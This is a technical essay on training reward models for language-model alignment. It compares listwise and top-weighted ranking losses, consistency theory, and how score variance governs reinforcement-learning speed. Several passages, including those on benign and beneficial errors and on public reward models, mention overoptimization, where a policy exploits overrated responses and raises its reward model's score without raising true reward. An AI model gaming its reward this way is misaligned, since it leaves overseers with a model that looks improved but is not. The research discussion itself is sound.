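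In *Accuracy at the Top* (2012), Boyd, Mohri and colleagues raise a different problem, how to define the top. Training for the first k items does not carry over to lists of another length, so they train for a fixed fraction of the scores. Reward models have the same problem. The best of four responses in a training ranking represents the top 25% of what the policy writes, but the winner in best-of-64 represents the top 1.6%. A loss that emphasizes first place in short training lists may therefore emphasize the wrong part of the distribution.

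### When preferences are nearly certain

Strong responses often appear in the data only in comparisons with weak ones. The order among the strong responses then depends on differences between win probabilities close to one, which are difficult to estimate.

Suppose A and B are both good responses and C is a bad one. Annotators prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is 4.60 higher than C's and B's is 3.89 higher than C's. The difference between these two gaps implies that annotators should prefer A to B 67% of the time.

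Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this inference is fragile. If one trained model gives A a 99.99% chance of beating C and another gives it 98.01%, the two look almost equally accurate on that comparison. But the first gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B (the paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its formula), and the second gives it 50%. Around the original figures, a small change in the estimate for A against C changes the prediction for A against B by more than 20 times as much.

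The data and the gradient do little to prevent this. In 100 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that C never beats A, and the loss on that pair then keeps falling however large the gap becomes. At a lead of 4.6, the gradient from each label that favours A is only 0.01, so an error in the size of the lead is slow to correct. This mechanism for neglect is more specific than the general shortage of top pairs, and a few direct comparisons of A with B would largely fix it.

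Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the region of high sensitivity is smaller for Plackett-Luce rankings of three or more items than for Bradley-Terry pairs. Katkuri and colleagues cite this result in favour of listwise training, but it supports their case less than it seems to, because the theorem concerns the probability of an entire ranking, whereas best-of-N depends on which of two scores is higher. For the same scores, Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry give A the same chance of beating B.

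The researchers also tested for fragility in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training data compared a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, the second beat the third at rates from 0% to 100%, and the first and third were never compared. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Not all of these jumps occurred where the theory predicted, which the researchers think may reflect existing biases in the model or difficulties in optimization.

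### Guarantees that depend on the margin

Theoretical guarantees for deep reward models also depend on how clearly the best response wins. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret from choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Their bound is proportional to

(squared error of the reward model)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

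where α runs from 0, for no assumption about clear preferences, towards 1, for a best response that wins by a clear margin on nearly every prompt. Reducing the squared error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of only 10 when α is 0, but by nearly 1,000 when α is close to 1. The guarantee also requires good coverage, and it breaks down if some responses hardly ever appear in comparisons.

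In simulations with two possible responses per prompt, Luo and colleagues replaced between 10% and 80% of the training labels with near coin flips. Regret was higher and more variable when more labels were ambiguous.

Regret measures the quality lost by choosing a worse response, and little is lost when the second-best response is nearly as good as the best. These results therefore don't confirm that close contests at the top are where reward models fail. If annotators are unsure only because two responses are almost equally good, noisy labels at the top do limited harm. The critics' argument is stronger where annotators are unsure for another reason, such as a long proof with an error that most of them miss. Labels can then split almost evenly even though one response is much better.

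### How to test for neglect

A reward model will usually be less accurate within the top ten responses than over the whole list, because the top responses are closer together in true reward. A direct test therefore has to separate a pair's position from its difficulty by comparing top pairs with lower-ranked pairs that have the same gap in true reward. If accuracy is equal on both, the model is not neglecting the top in particular.

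Experiments could also help distinguish the possible causes. If limited capacity is responsible, the shortfall should shrink as the reward model gets larger. If comparisons among strong responses are too scarce, adding more of them should help more than adding the same number of random comparisons. If label noise is responsible, collecting several labels per pair should help.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) carried out part of such a test. They ranked the responses to each prompt by the score of a reward model that stood in for true reward, divided the ranking into bins, and measured other reward models' accuracy on pairs drawn from different bins. The results they discuss cover how well each of these accuracies predicts the regret of the optimized policy, but not how accuracy changes from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Researchers could measure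 this change with the same set-up if they also matched pairs by their gap in true reward.

Even then, accuracy by position would count every mistake within a bin equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some misrankings are harmless or even helpful when a policy trains on the scores. It proposes alternative measures that account for the harm of each mistake. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

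## Listwise and top-weighted training objectives

NDCG depends on a reward model's scores only through the order they produce. A small change to one score doesn't affect the metric until two responses trade places, when the metric jumps. Its gradient is therefore either zero or undefined, as Burges and colleagues pointed out, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Search researchers have devised several substitutes with useful gradients, which differ widely in how much weight they give to errors near the top of the list.

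To compare the objectives on the five-response example, suppose a reward model scores the responses 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same as their true grades. Swapping the scores of either the best two or the worst two responses raises the ordinary pairwise loss, summed over all ten pairs, by exactly 1.

### ListMLE

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, proposed ListMLE, which fits the Plackett-Luce model by maximum likelihood. At each of that model's successive choices, the chance of picking a remaining item is proportional to e^score. If s₁ is the score of the response that annotators ranked first, s₂ the score of the one they ranked second, and so on down to s_K, the loss is

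loss = −Σᵢ log( e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sᵢ₊₁) + … + e^(s_K)) )

With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Since the first pick comes first, it is natural to assume that ListMLE cares most about the top. It doesn't. When two neighbours with scores a and b (a being higher) exchange scores, the loss rises by

log( (e^a + R) / (e^b + R) )

where R is the sum of e^score over everything ranked below them. For the bottom pair R is zero, and the loss rises by the full gap a − b. Further up, R is larger and the rise is smaller. In the five-response example, the bottom swap adds 1.00 to the loss and the top swap only 0.74, so for equal score gaps ListMLE is slightly weighted towards the bottom.

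In *Position-Aware ListMLE*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rankings of five documents, one that swaps the first two and one that reverses the last three. ListMLE gives the first a lower loss (3.21 against 4.72), although its NDCG is worse (0.87 against 0.99). The comparison is a little unfair, because reversing three documents creates three pairwise errors and swapping two creates only one. But the five-response example, which has one error in each ranking, supports the same conclusion.

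They fix this by multiplying the i-th term of the sum by a weight that falls as i increases. With NDCG's discounts as the weights, the top swap in the five-response example raises the loss about twice as much as the bottom swap. With the gains (15, 7, 3 and 1) as the weights, it raises the loss 13 times as much. At the extreme, a developer could keep only the first term, which trains the model to pick the best response and ignores the order of the rest.

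### ListNet

Listwise training began a year before ListMLE with ListNet, which Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Learning to Rank*. It turns the labels into one probability distribution and the scores into another, then trains the scores to match:

p_j = e^(label_j) / Σ e^(label_k), q_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k), loss = −Σ p_j log q_j

In principle, the two distributions should cover every possible ordering of the items, and five items have 120 orderings. To keep the computation manageable, ListNet uses only the probability that each item comes first. *Stochastic Top-k ListNet* (2015) calls this "a harsh approximation" and extends the method to the first k places. With five items and k = 2, each distribution has 20 probabilities.

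The shortcut makes ListNet top-weighted. In the five-response example, the target probabilities are 63.6%, 23.4%, 8.6%, 3.2% and 1.2%, and swapping two neighbours' scores raises the loss by the difference between their targets. Swapping the top two scores therefore adds 0.402 to the loss and swapping the bottom two adds 0.020, a ratio of 20. This ratio depends on the scale of the labels, and drops to 2.1 if a developer rescales the same grades to run from 0 to 1.

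Xia and colleagues objected that ListNet's loss is lowest at one particular score gap, so the loss rises if the gap is wider, even when the order is correct. This is a fair objection for search rankers, but the property may be an advantage for reward models, because reinforcement learning uses the score gaps and ListNet trains them to match the gaps between labels.

### LambdaRank and its descendants

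LambdaRank weights each pair's push by the NDCG change from swapping the two responses at their current positions:

push = (1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)) × |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |dᵢ − dⱼ| / (maximum DCG)

Here G is a response's gain and d is the discount at its position, one divided by log₂(position + 1). With the five responses in the correct order, the weights on the top and bottom pairs are

top two: (15 − 7) × (1 − 0.631) / 21.347 = 0.138

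bottom two: (1 − 0) × (0.431 − 0.387) / 21.347 = 0.00205

The first is about 67 times the second. The exponential gain contributes a factor of 8 and the discount a factor of 8.4, so using the grades themselves as gains would reduce the ratio to 8.4.

The pair with the heaviest weight, however, is the best and worst responses (0.431), not the best two. The four pairs that include the best response carry 87% of the total weight, so LambdaRank mostly works to keep the best response ahead of the others. The logistic factor then shrinks the push on pairs that the model already separates widely. With scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the strongest push falls on the best two responses.

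The training code sorts the responses by their current scores, computes the weights and treats them as constants for that step. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ResLPO*, a method for ranking shop reviews. Because the weights change whenever the order changes, for years nobody knew what overall loss LambdaRank minimized, if any. Burges describes an empirical check that moves a trained model's parameters in 459 random directions. If NDCG falls every time, researchers can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it.

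Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) supplied the missing theory in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, a probabilistic framework in which LambdaRank is a special case with a well-defined loss. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, adapted it to language models in the form

loss = Σ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |dᵢ − dⱼ| × log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

summed over pairs in which response i has the higher label. They train the policy directly, using the logarithm of its probability ratio to the starting model as the score, but the same loss works for a reward model. Cutting the metric off after the first few places takes more care. Jagerman and Qin, who derived losses for that case in 2022, describe the original framework's way of doing it as an unsound heuristic.

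LambdaMART applies the same pushes to boosted decision trees, adding one small tree at a time and fitting each to the pushes over the whole dataset. It is still the basis of the default ranking objective in XGBoost, a popular library for such trees. Trees need a table of features instead of raw text, so LambdaMART suits reward models poorly. *LURE-RAG* (Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis, 2026) uses it for a related task, choosing documents for a language model to read, with 14 simple features and a label for how much each document improves the model's answer. The paper's neural version weights each pair by 1/rankᵢ − 1/rankⱼ, with ranks taken from the labels. This weighting needs no gains, and it would weight the top pair of five responses 10 times as heavily as the bottom pair.

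### Smooth versions of NDCG

Another approach is to smooth the metric so that it has a gradient. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) tests two ways of doing this on language models.

ApproxNDCG blurs the positions. A response's position is one plus the number of responses that outscore it, and ApproxNDCG replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid:

position of j ≈ 1 + Σ σ(α(sᵢ − s_j)), summed over the other responses i

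The constant α sets the sharpness of the sigmoid. At α = 1, the best of the five responses has an approximate position of 1.45, and the perfect order scores 0.83 instead of 1. At α = 10, the approximation is almost exact, but the sigmoid's slope at a gap of one point is about 430 times smaller than at α = 1, so the model would hardly learn from a pair it ranked in the wrong order by a full point. Zhao and colleagues used α = 25, which suits their scores but would probably need retuning for a reward model whose scores are further apart.

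NeuralNDCG blurs the sorting. It computes a table of soft assignments, in which row i spreads position i over all n responses:

row i = softmax( ((n + 1 − 2i) × s − A) / τ )

Here s is the list of scores, and A contains the sum of the absolute differences between each response's score and the others. With τ = 1, the first row for the five responses assigns 72% of first place to the best response, 27% to the second and 1% to the third. Rescaling then makes the columns add up to one as well, and the method computes NDCG from the blended gains. A lower τ brings the table closer to a true sort but makes the gradients more variable.

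### The P-norm push

Rudin's P-norm push needs only two grades, good and bad. In its logistic form the loss is

loss = Σ over bad responses k of ( Σ over good responses i of log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − s_k)) )^p

The inner sum roughly counts the good responses that a bad one outranks. With p = 1 the objective is the ordinary pairwise loss, and larger values of p put more weight on bad responses that outrank many good ones. One bad response above three good ones makes three errors, as do three bad responses that each outrank one good response. If each error counts as 1, both cases have a loss of 3 at p = 1, but at p = 4 the first has a loss of 3^4 = 81 and the second still has a loss of 3.

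This method's weakness for reward models is that its labels have only two grades. If a developer labels the best two of the five responses good and the rest bad, neither swap changes the loss, because each is between responses with the same grade. The method keeps bad responses away from the top but doesn't separate excellent responses from good ones.

The other objectives do respond to at least one of the swaps, to very different degrees:

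| Objective | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic loss | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| ListMLE | 0.745 | 1.000 | 0.7 |
| ListMLE weighted by NDCG's discounts | 0.839 | 0.431 | 1.9 |
| ListNet, grades from 0 to 4 | 0.402 | 0.0200 | 20 |
| Pairwise loss with LambdaRank weights | 0.129 | 0.0038 | 34 |
| ApproxNDCG, α = 1 | 0.064 | 0.0017 | 39 |
| NDCG itself | 0.138 | 0.0021 | 67 |

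The first two numeric columns show how much the loss rises or, in the last two rows, how much the metric falls. A high ratio is appropriate only if the gains are right.

### What consistency guarantees

A training loss is consistent with a metric if minimizing the loss also gives the best achievable value of the metric, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any scoring function. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) treats consistency as a minimum requirement, which many popular ranking losses do not meet.

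The metric matters as much as the loss. Xia and colleagues proved that, under a condition on how rankings are distributed, ListMLE is consistent with a metric that gives full marks to a perfect ranking and none to any other. Under this metric, swapping the last two items is as bad as reversing the whole list.

Cossock and Zhang showed in 2006 that plain regression is consistent with DCG, even though its loss treats each response separately and ignores position. Annotators disagree, so a response has a range of possible gains, and sorting responses by their average gain gives the highest expected DCG. Predicting each gain with a squared-error loss yields that average. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) builds on Cossock and Zhang's argument to prove the same consistency for a new family of listwise losses.

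NDCG divides the gains by the best possible DCG for the list before averaging, so a loss is consistent with NDCG if and only if minimizing it orders responses by their average normalized gain. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang derived this condition in 2011, and Duchi and colleagues recover essentially the same one. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) obtains a family of such losses from one construction.

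The choice of target can change which response ranks first. Suppose half the annotators give response A a grade of 3 and the other half give it 0, while everyone gives response B a 2. A's average gain is 3.5 and B's is 3, so a loss consistent with DCG puts A first. After normalization, the averages are 0.39 for A and 0.67 for B, so a loss consistent with NDCG puts B first. A and B tie in direct comparisons. These differences would remain even with unlimited data, because each objective defines the best ranking differently.

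ListNet's cross-entropy is not consistent with NDCG in general. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) argues that it is consistent in two common situations: when the data have graded relevance judgments and when each query has exactly one click. In reward modeling, an annotator's choice of the best of K responses is analogous to a single click, so the loss would suit that kind of data well.

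The results for pairwise losses are worse. One goal is to order responses so that the order contradicts as few of the annotators' comparisons as possible. Duchi and colleagues show that finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no loss that is easy to minimize, which includes most convex losses, can be consistent with this goal. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in 2012 that convex losses are inconsistent with it whether or not P = NP. Convex losses are also inconsistent with two search metrics, average precision and expected reciprocal rank.

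Duchi and colleagues found that the usual convex pairwise losses can fail even when the best order is easy to find. This happens in the earlier example, where 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. If each pair is compared equally often, the order A, B, C contradicts the fewest comparisons, but minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss puts B first.

The recovery argument still stands, because it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the recovered scores give the right order for any of these goals. The consistency results matter when preferences don't follow the model. NDCG is then an easier target than pairwise agreement, because it needs only one average per response and no search over orderings.

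NDCG needs a grade for every response. Duchi and colleagues consider such grades expensive to collect and hard to trust, and note that people are better at comparing two things. They therefore combine many partial judgments of each query into scores before training. Most preference datasets have only one comparison per response, so there is almost nothing to combine.

These consistency theorems also do not show whether top weighting helps. The argument for top weighting is about models with limited capacity trained on limited data, and the theorems do not cover that case.

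### Lists and grades for reward models

These objectives add nothing on the most common kind of preference data, which has two responses per prompt and a label for the winner. ListMLE is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss there, and so is ListNet if its target puts all the probability on the winner. LambdaRank weights every pair by the same factor, 0.369. These objectives can help only when the data has longer lists or graded labels.

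Using grades on lists of two can even emphasize the wrong pairs. Because LambdaRank divides by each list's maximum DCG, a pair with grades 4 and 3 gets a weight of 0.152, while a pair with grades 1 and 0 gets 0.369. The loss therefore puts more weight on separating terrible from poor than good from excellent, which is presumably the opposite of what its users want. This can happen because NDCG is top-weighted only within each list, not across prompts. Liu and colleagues' version avoids the problem by omitting the division.

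The grades for longer lists usually come from another model. Zhao and colleagues scored eight responses per prompt with an existing reward model. Liu and colleagues labeled each response with its average probability of beating the others in its list, taken either from a model that compares pairs or from human rankings. Labels from human rankings look like grades but record only the order of the responses, so a strict ranking of five always produces 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, whether the best response won narrowly or easily.

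Both teams use labels between 0 and 1 with the standard gain, 2^label − 1, which is almost linear over that range. If the five responses had labels of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the top pair's LambdaRank weight would be 14 times the bottom pair's, instead of 67 times. Two developers can therefore use the same loss but get very different amounts of top weighting because their labels have different ranges.

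Measured agreement with such labels also depends on the metric. To check labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jiang and colleagues had three people and GPT-4o rank lists of up to 50 reviews. NDCG between these rankings and the labels was 0.955 to 0.980, near the maximum of 1, but Kendall's tau was only 0.696 to 0.760. Ignoring ties, that means 12% to 15% of pairs were in the opposite order.

### Memory and compute

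A reward model scores each response separately, so K responses take K passes through the network under any of these losses. Listwise training can save work compared with processing each pair on its own. Eight responses form 28 pairs, which would need 56 passes instead of 8. Computing the loss takes very little work compared with a pass through a large network, so some of the research on making ranking losses efficient matters little here. For example, *Top-N-Rank* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation for a recommender's loss from quadratic to linear in the number of items, which is valuable when users have rated hundreds of films but not for lists of eight responses.

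Memory is the tighter limit. Computing any gradient of the loss requires all K scores, so a simple implementation stores the network's intermediate results for all K responses at once. With eight responses of 1,000 tokens each, it stores results for 8,000 tokens per prompt, compared with 2,000 for a pair.

An old trick from RankNet avoids this problem. Burges noticed that the gradients of all the pairwise losses with respect to a document's score add up to a single number, so the network needs only one update per document. This cut RankNet's training time from nearly quadratic to nearly linear in the number of documents per query. For a reward model, the program can score all K responses without storing intermediate results, compute the total for each response, and then run the responses through again one at a time, multiplying each score's gradient by its total. The extra forward pass adds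 roughly a third to the compute, on the usual estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass.

Longer lists also reduce variety. A batch of 64 responses covers 32 prompts in pairs but only eight prompts in lists of eight.

### Gain and discount when only one response counts

Best-of-N delivers only one response, so it needs a different discount from NDCG's, and simple counting supplies one. Suppose a developer has K labelled responses to a prompt, draws N of them at random and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. The response at position k wins if it is in the draw and the other N − 1 all come from the K − k responses ranked below it. Its chance of winning is therefore

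C(K − k, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With these chances as the discounts, DCG equals the average gain of the response that best-of-N returns. For a list of five, they are:

| Position | Best-of-2 | Best-of-3 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-5 | NDCG's discount, scaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.21 |
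| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The penalty for swapping two responses depends on the difference between the discounts at their ranks. For best-of-2, this difference is the same for every adjacent pair of ranks, so swapping the top two matters more than swapping the bottom two only if their difference in gain is larger. This is close to a pairwise loss weighted by strength of preference, like the scaled Bradley-Terry loss that did well in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For best-of-5, only the first place counts. A developer could replace the usual discount in LambdaRank with any of these columns.

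The formula works only when N is no larger than K, and few developers will label 64 responses per prompt to prepare for best-of-64. A gentler discount is probably safer for short lists, because the second- and third-best of four responses may both be strong, and a top-only loss would discard the comparison between them. This counting argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because it uses many responses to each prompt.

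The gain deserves as much thought as the discount. In the earlier example, the exponential gain favoured a response that half the annotators loved and half hated over one that everyone thought was fairly good. With the grades themselves as gains, the divisive response averages 1.5 and the other averages 2, so the order reverses. An exponential gain favours risky responses, which may suit a user who wants a brilliant opening line for a story and can ask again, but hardly one who wants medical advice. If the labels already measure what the developer cares about, the natural gain is the label itself.

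### Amplified label noise

Label errors do more harm when they fall on heavily weighted pairs. If an annotator reverses the best two of the five responses, LambdaRank pushes in the wrong direction 67 times as hard as it would if the annotator had reversed the worst two. The pairwise loss would push equally hard in both cases.

Uneven weights also use data less efficiently. If the errors on different pairs were independent, an average over the ten pairs with LambdaRank's weights would be as noisy as a plain average over 4.6 pairs. The average is actually noisier than that, because 87% of the weight falls on the four pairs that include the response labelled best, and a single bad label can corrupt all four.

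The highest label is also unusually likely to be too high. Suppose the true quality of eight responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the labels contain random errors with the same spread. On average, the response with the highest label is labeled 2.0 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.0 above, while the best response is 1.4 above. An exponential gain then amplifies the error in the label along with the true quality.

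Liang and colleagues argue the opposite for recommender systems, where they consider the lower-ranked ratings less reliable. They find that cutting DCG off after the first N items substantially improves the top of the list. Lower ranks could also be less reliable when an annotator ranks nine responses, starting carefully and then losing patience. So top weighting may reduce noise or amplify it, depending on where annotators make their mistakes. A developer can find out by having a second annotator label a sample of lists and comparing the disagreement at the top with the disagreement further down. If the top is noisier, it would be sensible to collect extra labels for the two or three leading candidates in each list before increasing their weight.

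## The case that ordering alone does not make a good reward model

Listwise and top-weighted losses are meant to improve the ordering, or at least the top of it. The third position is that even a perfect ordering is not enough for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N uses the scores once, to pick a winner, whereas reinforcement learning uses them at every step to set the direction and size of the policy's update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how quickly a policy learns from a given reward model. It finds that the speed depends on how far apart the scores are on the responses the policy writes, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

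### Score variance

For a given prompt, score variance is the average squared difference between the score of a response written by the policy and the policy's average score V. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Responses that the policy almost never writes hardly affect it.

Suppose a reward model gives three decent responses scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, and gives a terrible one −1. The score variance is 0.99 for a weak policy that writes the terrible response half the time. It is 0.004, about 250 times lower, for a better policy that writes the terrible response one time in a thousand, even though the reward model and its ordering are the same.

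Low variance slows learning because reinforcement learning works by promoting responses that beat the average. The simplest policy to analyze has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, and converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax. The slope of the average score with respect to a response's logit is then

push = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r(y) its score. The squares of these pushes add up to at most the score variance, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). The whole gradient is therefore no longer than the standard deviation of the scores. If all the likely responses score about the same, the policy has almost no slope to climb.

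A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. For ordinary language models, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (score variance)^(1/3)

where the variance is for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score, with or without a KL penalty. It is only a lower bound, so high variance allows fast learning but does not guarantee it.

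### A perfect ordering that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues then prove that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. Their accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly equal scores, so raising the true reward can take arbitrarily long. Their inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to a single good response and low scores to the rest, which it ranks in reverse. With 1,000 possible responses, its pairwise accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet with this model, the time needed to raise the true reward is at most proportional to one divided by the good response's starting probability.

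Slow and fast reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the theorem does not show that accuracy is harmful. The inaccurate model also ranks a good response first. The construction is therefore stronger evidence against pairwise accuracy than against metrics that depend mainly on the top-ranked responses.

Best-of-N, by contrast, uses only the order. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better in best-of-N than a perfectly accurate one. The inaccurate model would do badly. If the policy writes the good response 1% of the time, best-of-16 has only a 15% chance of drawing it, and otherwise returns the worst of the 16.

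### Testing the theory on language models

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 33,000 prompts, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy instead of the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept the ordering perfect but left almost no spread in the scores on those prompts.

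| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

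They optimized the policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that here sampled two responses per prompt and pushed them apart in proportion to the difference in their scores. The flattened model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly, but with longer training the true reward levels off sooner under a learned model and may fall. The accurate models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

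The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and several other changes to the setup. The table shows how each property correlates, across the six reward models, with the gain in true reward after one epoch.

| Set-up | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance averaged with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
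| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different score normalization | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance alone was a strong predictor only in the first set-up. Variance and accuracy together predicted better in all five, which fits the theory that variance determines how fast the policy increases its reward, and accuracy determines whether that increase is useful.

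This is weaker evidence for variance than the headline correlation suggests. Score variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the main experiment identically, so only the artificially flattened model helps tell the two explanations apart. The two rankings differed in the last set-up, but variance predicted little there. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the trained models' similar variances, which ranged only from 0.685 to 0.755.

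The results also depend on how the scores are normalized. To compare reward models fairly, the researchers divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts together. This makes the total variance 1, so "score variance" in these tables is roughly the share of a model's spread that lies within prompts. ArmoRM's 0.256 means that about three-quarters of its spread came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. When the researchers instead gave every model the same average variance within prompts during training, the correlation between the original variance measure and the gain in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28.

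### The same reward model for different policies

Which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, because score variance depends on what the policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove this with two excellent responses, A and B. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for B. A policy that often writes A but rarely B learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The result is reversed for a policy that often writes B but rarely A, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

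They also trained several policies against four public reward models. The last three columns of the table show the gain in true reward for each smaller policy.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
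| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy had a different best reward model, although the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest score variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' responses, so much of that rise did not carry over to the true reward. With Pythia-1B, its own score went up by 0.474 and the true reward by only 0.108.

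The best reward model depended less on the policy when the policies had about 3 billion parameters. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest average gain for all three of these policies, though for one of them the differences between reward models were within the variation between runs. A developer can't assume that a benchmark's top reward model will be the best for a particular policy, but these results don't show that the choice is arbitrary.

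### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses the same push formula to ask which scoring mistakes matter. Two kinds are usually benign.

A wrong score does little harm if it is still below the policy's average. If the average is 0, a bad response loses probability whether it scores −0.5 or −0.9. The average rises during training, so the response stays below it. The exception is a mistake about the best response, because the policy needs to learn that response.

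The second is a wrong score on an improbable response, because the score's effect on the policy is multiplied by the response's probability. The formal guarantee is narrow, however, since the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. At the learning rate in the paper's simulations, an error of size 1 is guaranteed to shift the policy's probabilities by no more than 0.01 in total after ten steps only if the response starts with a probability below about one in a million. With longer training, the policy can still find an overrated response that was rare at the start and produce it more often, and overoptimization often happens this way.

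Scoring a bad response above the best one is a familiar harmful error. The paper adds that giving a middling score to a bad but likely response can also be harmful, because the policy may settle on that response for a long time even though the best response scores higher.

The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. In the paper's main example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The policy starts out writing the mediocre response half the time and the best one only 5% of the time. The pushes at the first step are:

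| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Push using the true rewards | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | −0.050 |
| Each bad response | 0.15 | −1 | −0.150 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the average reward starts at 0. The mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, so the best response loses probability. Almost all the probability then moves to the mediocre response, and the gradient nearly vanishes. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average starts at −0.9 and only the best response scores above it, so the best response's probability rises from the first step.

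At the paper's learning rate of 0.1, a direct calculation shows that the best response reaches a probability of one half after about 100 steps of training with the wrong score, but after more than 100,000 steps with the true rewards. The paper proves that this gap in training time grows without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks.

Whether the error helps depends on how long training lasts. After 50 steps, training on the true rewards has raised the average true reward from 0 to about 0.6, while training on the wrong score has left it near 0. A developer who stops early would do better with the accurate scores.

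This example also shows that the initial score variance does not fully predict how quickly a policy reaches the best response. The variance starts at 0.82 under the true rewards and only 0.19 under the flawed ones, yet the policy trained on the flawed rewards reaches the best response far sooner. Under the true rewards, the variance later falls sharply as the policy concentrates on one response.

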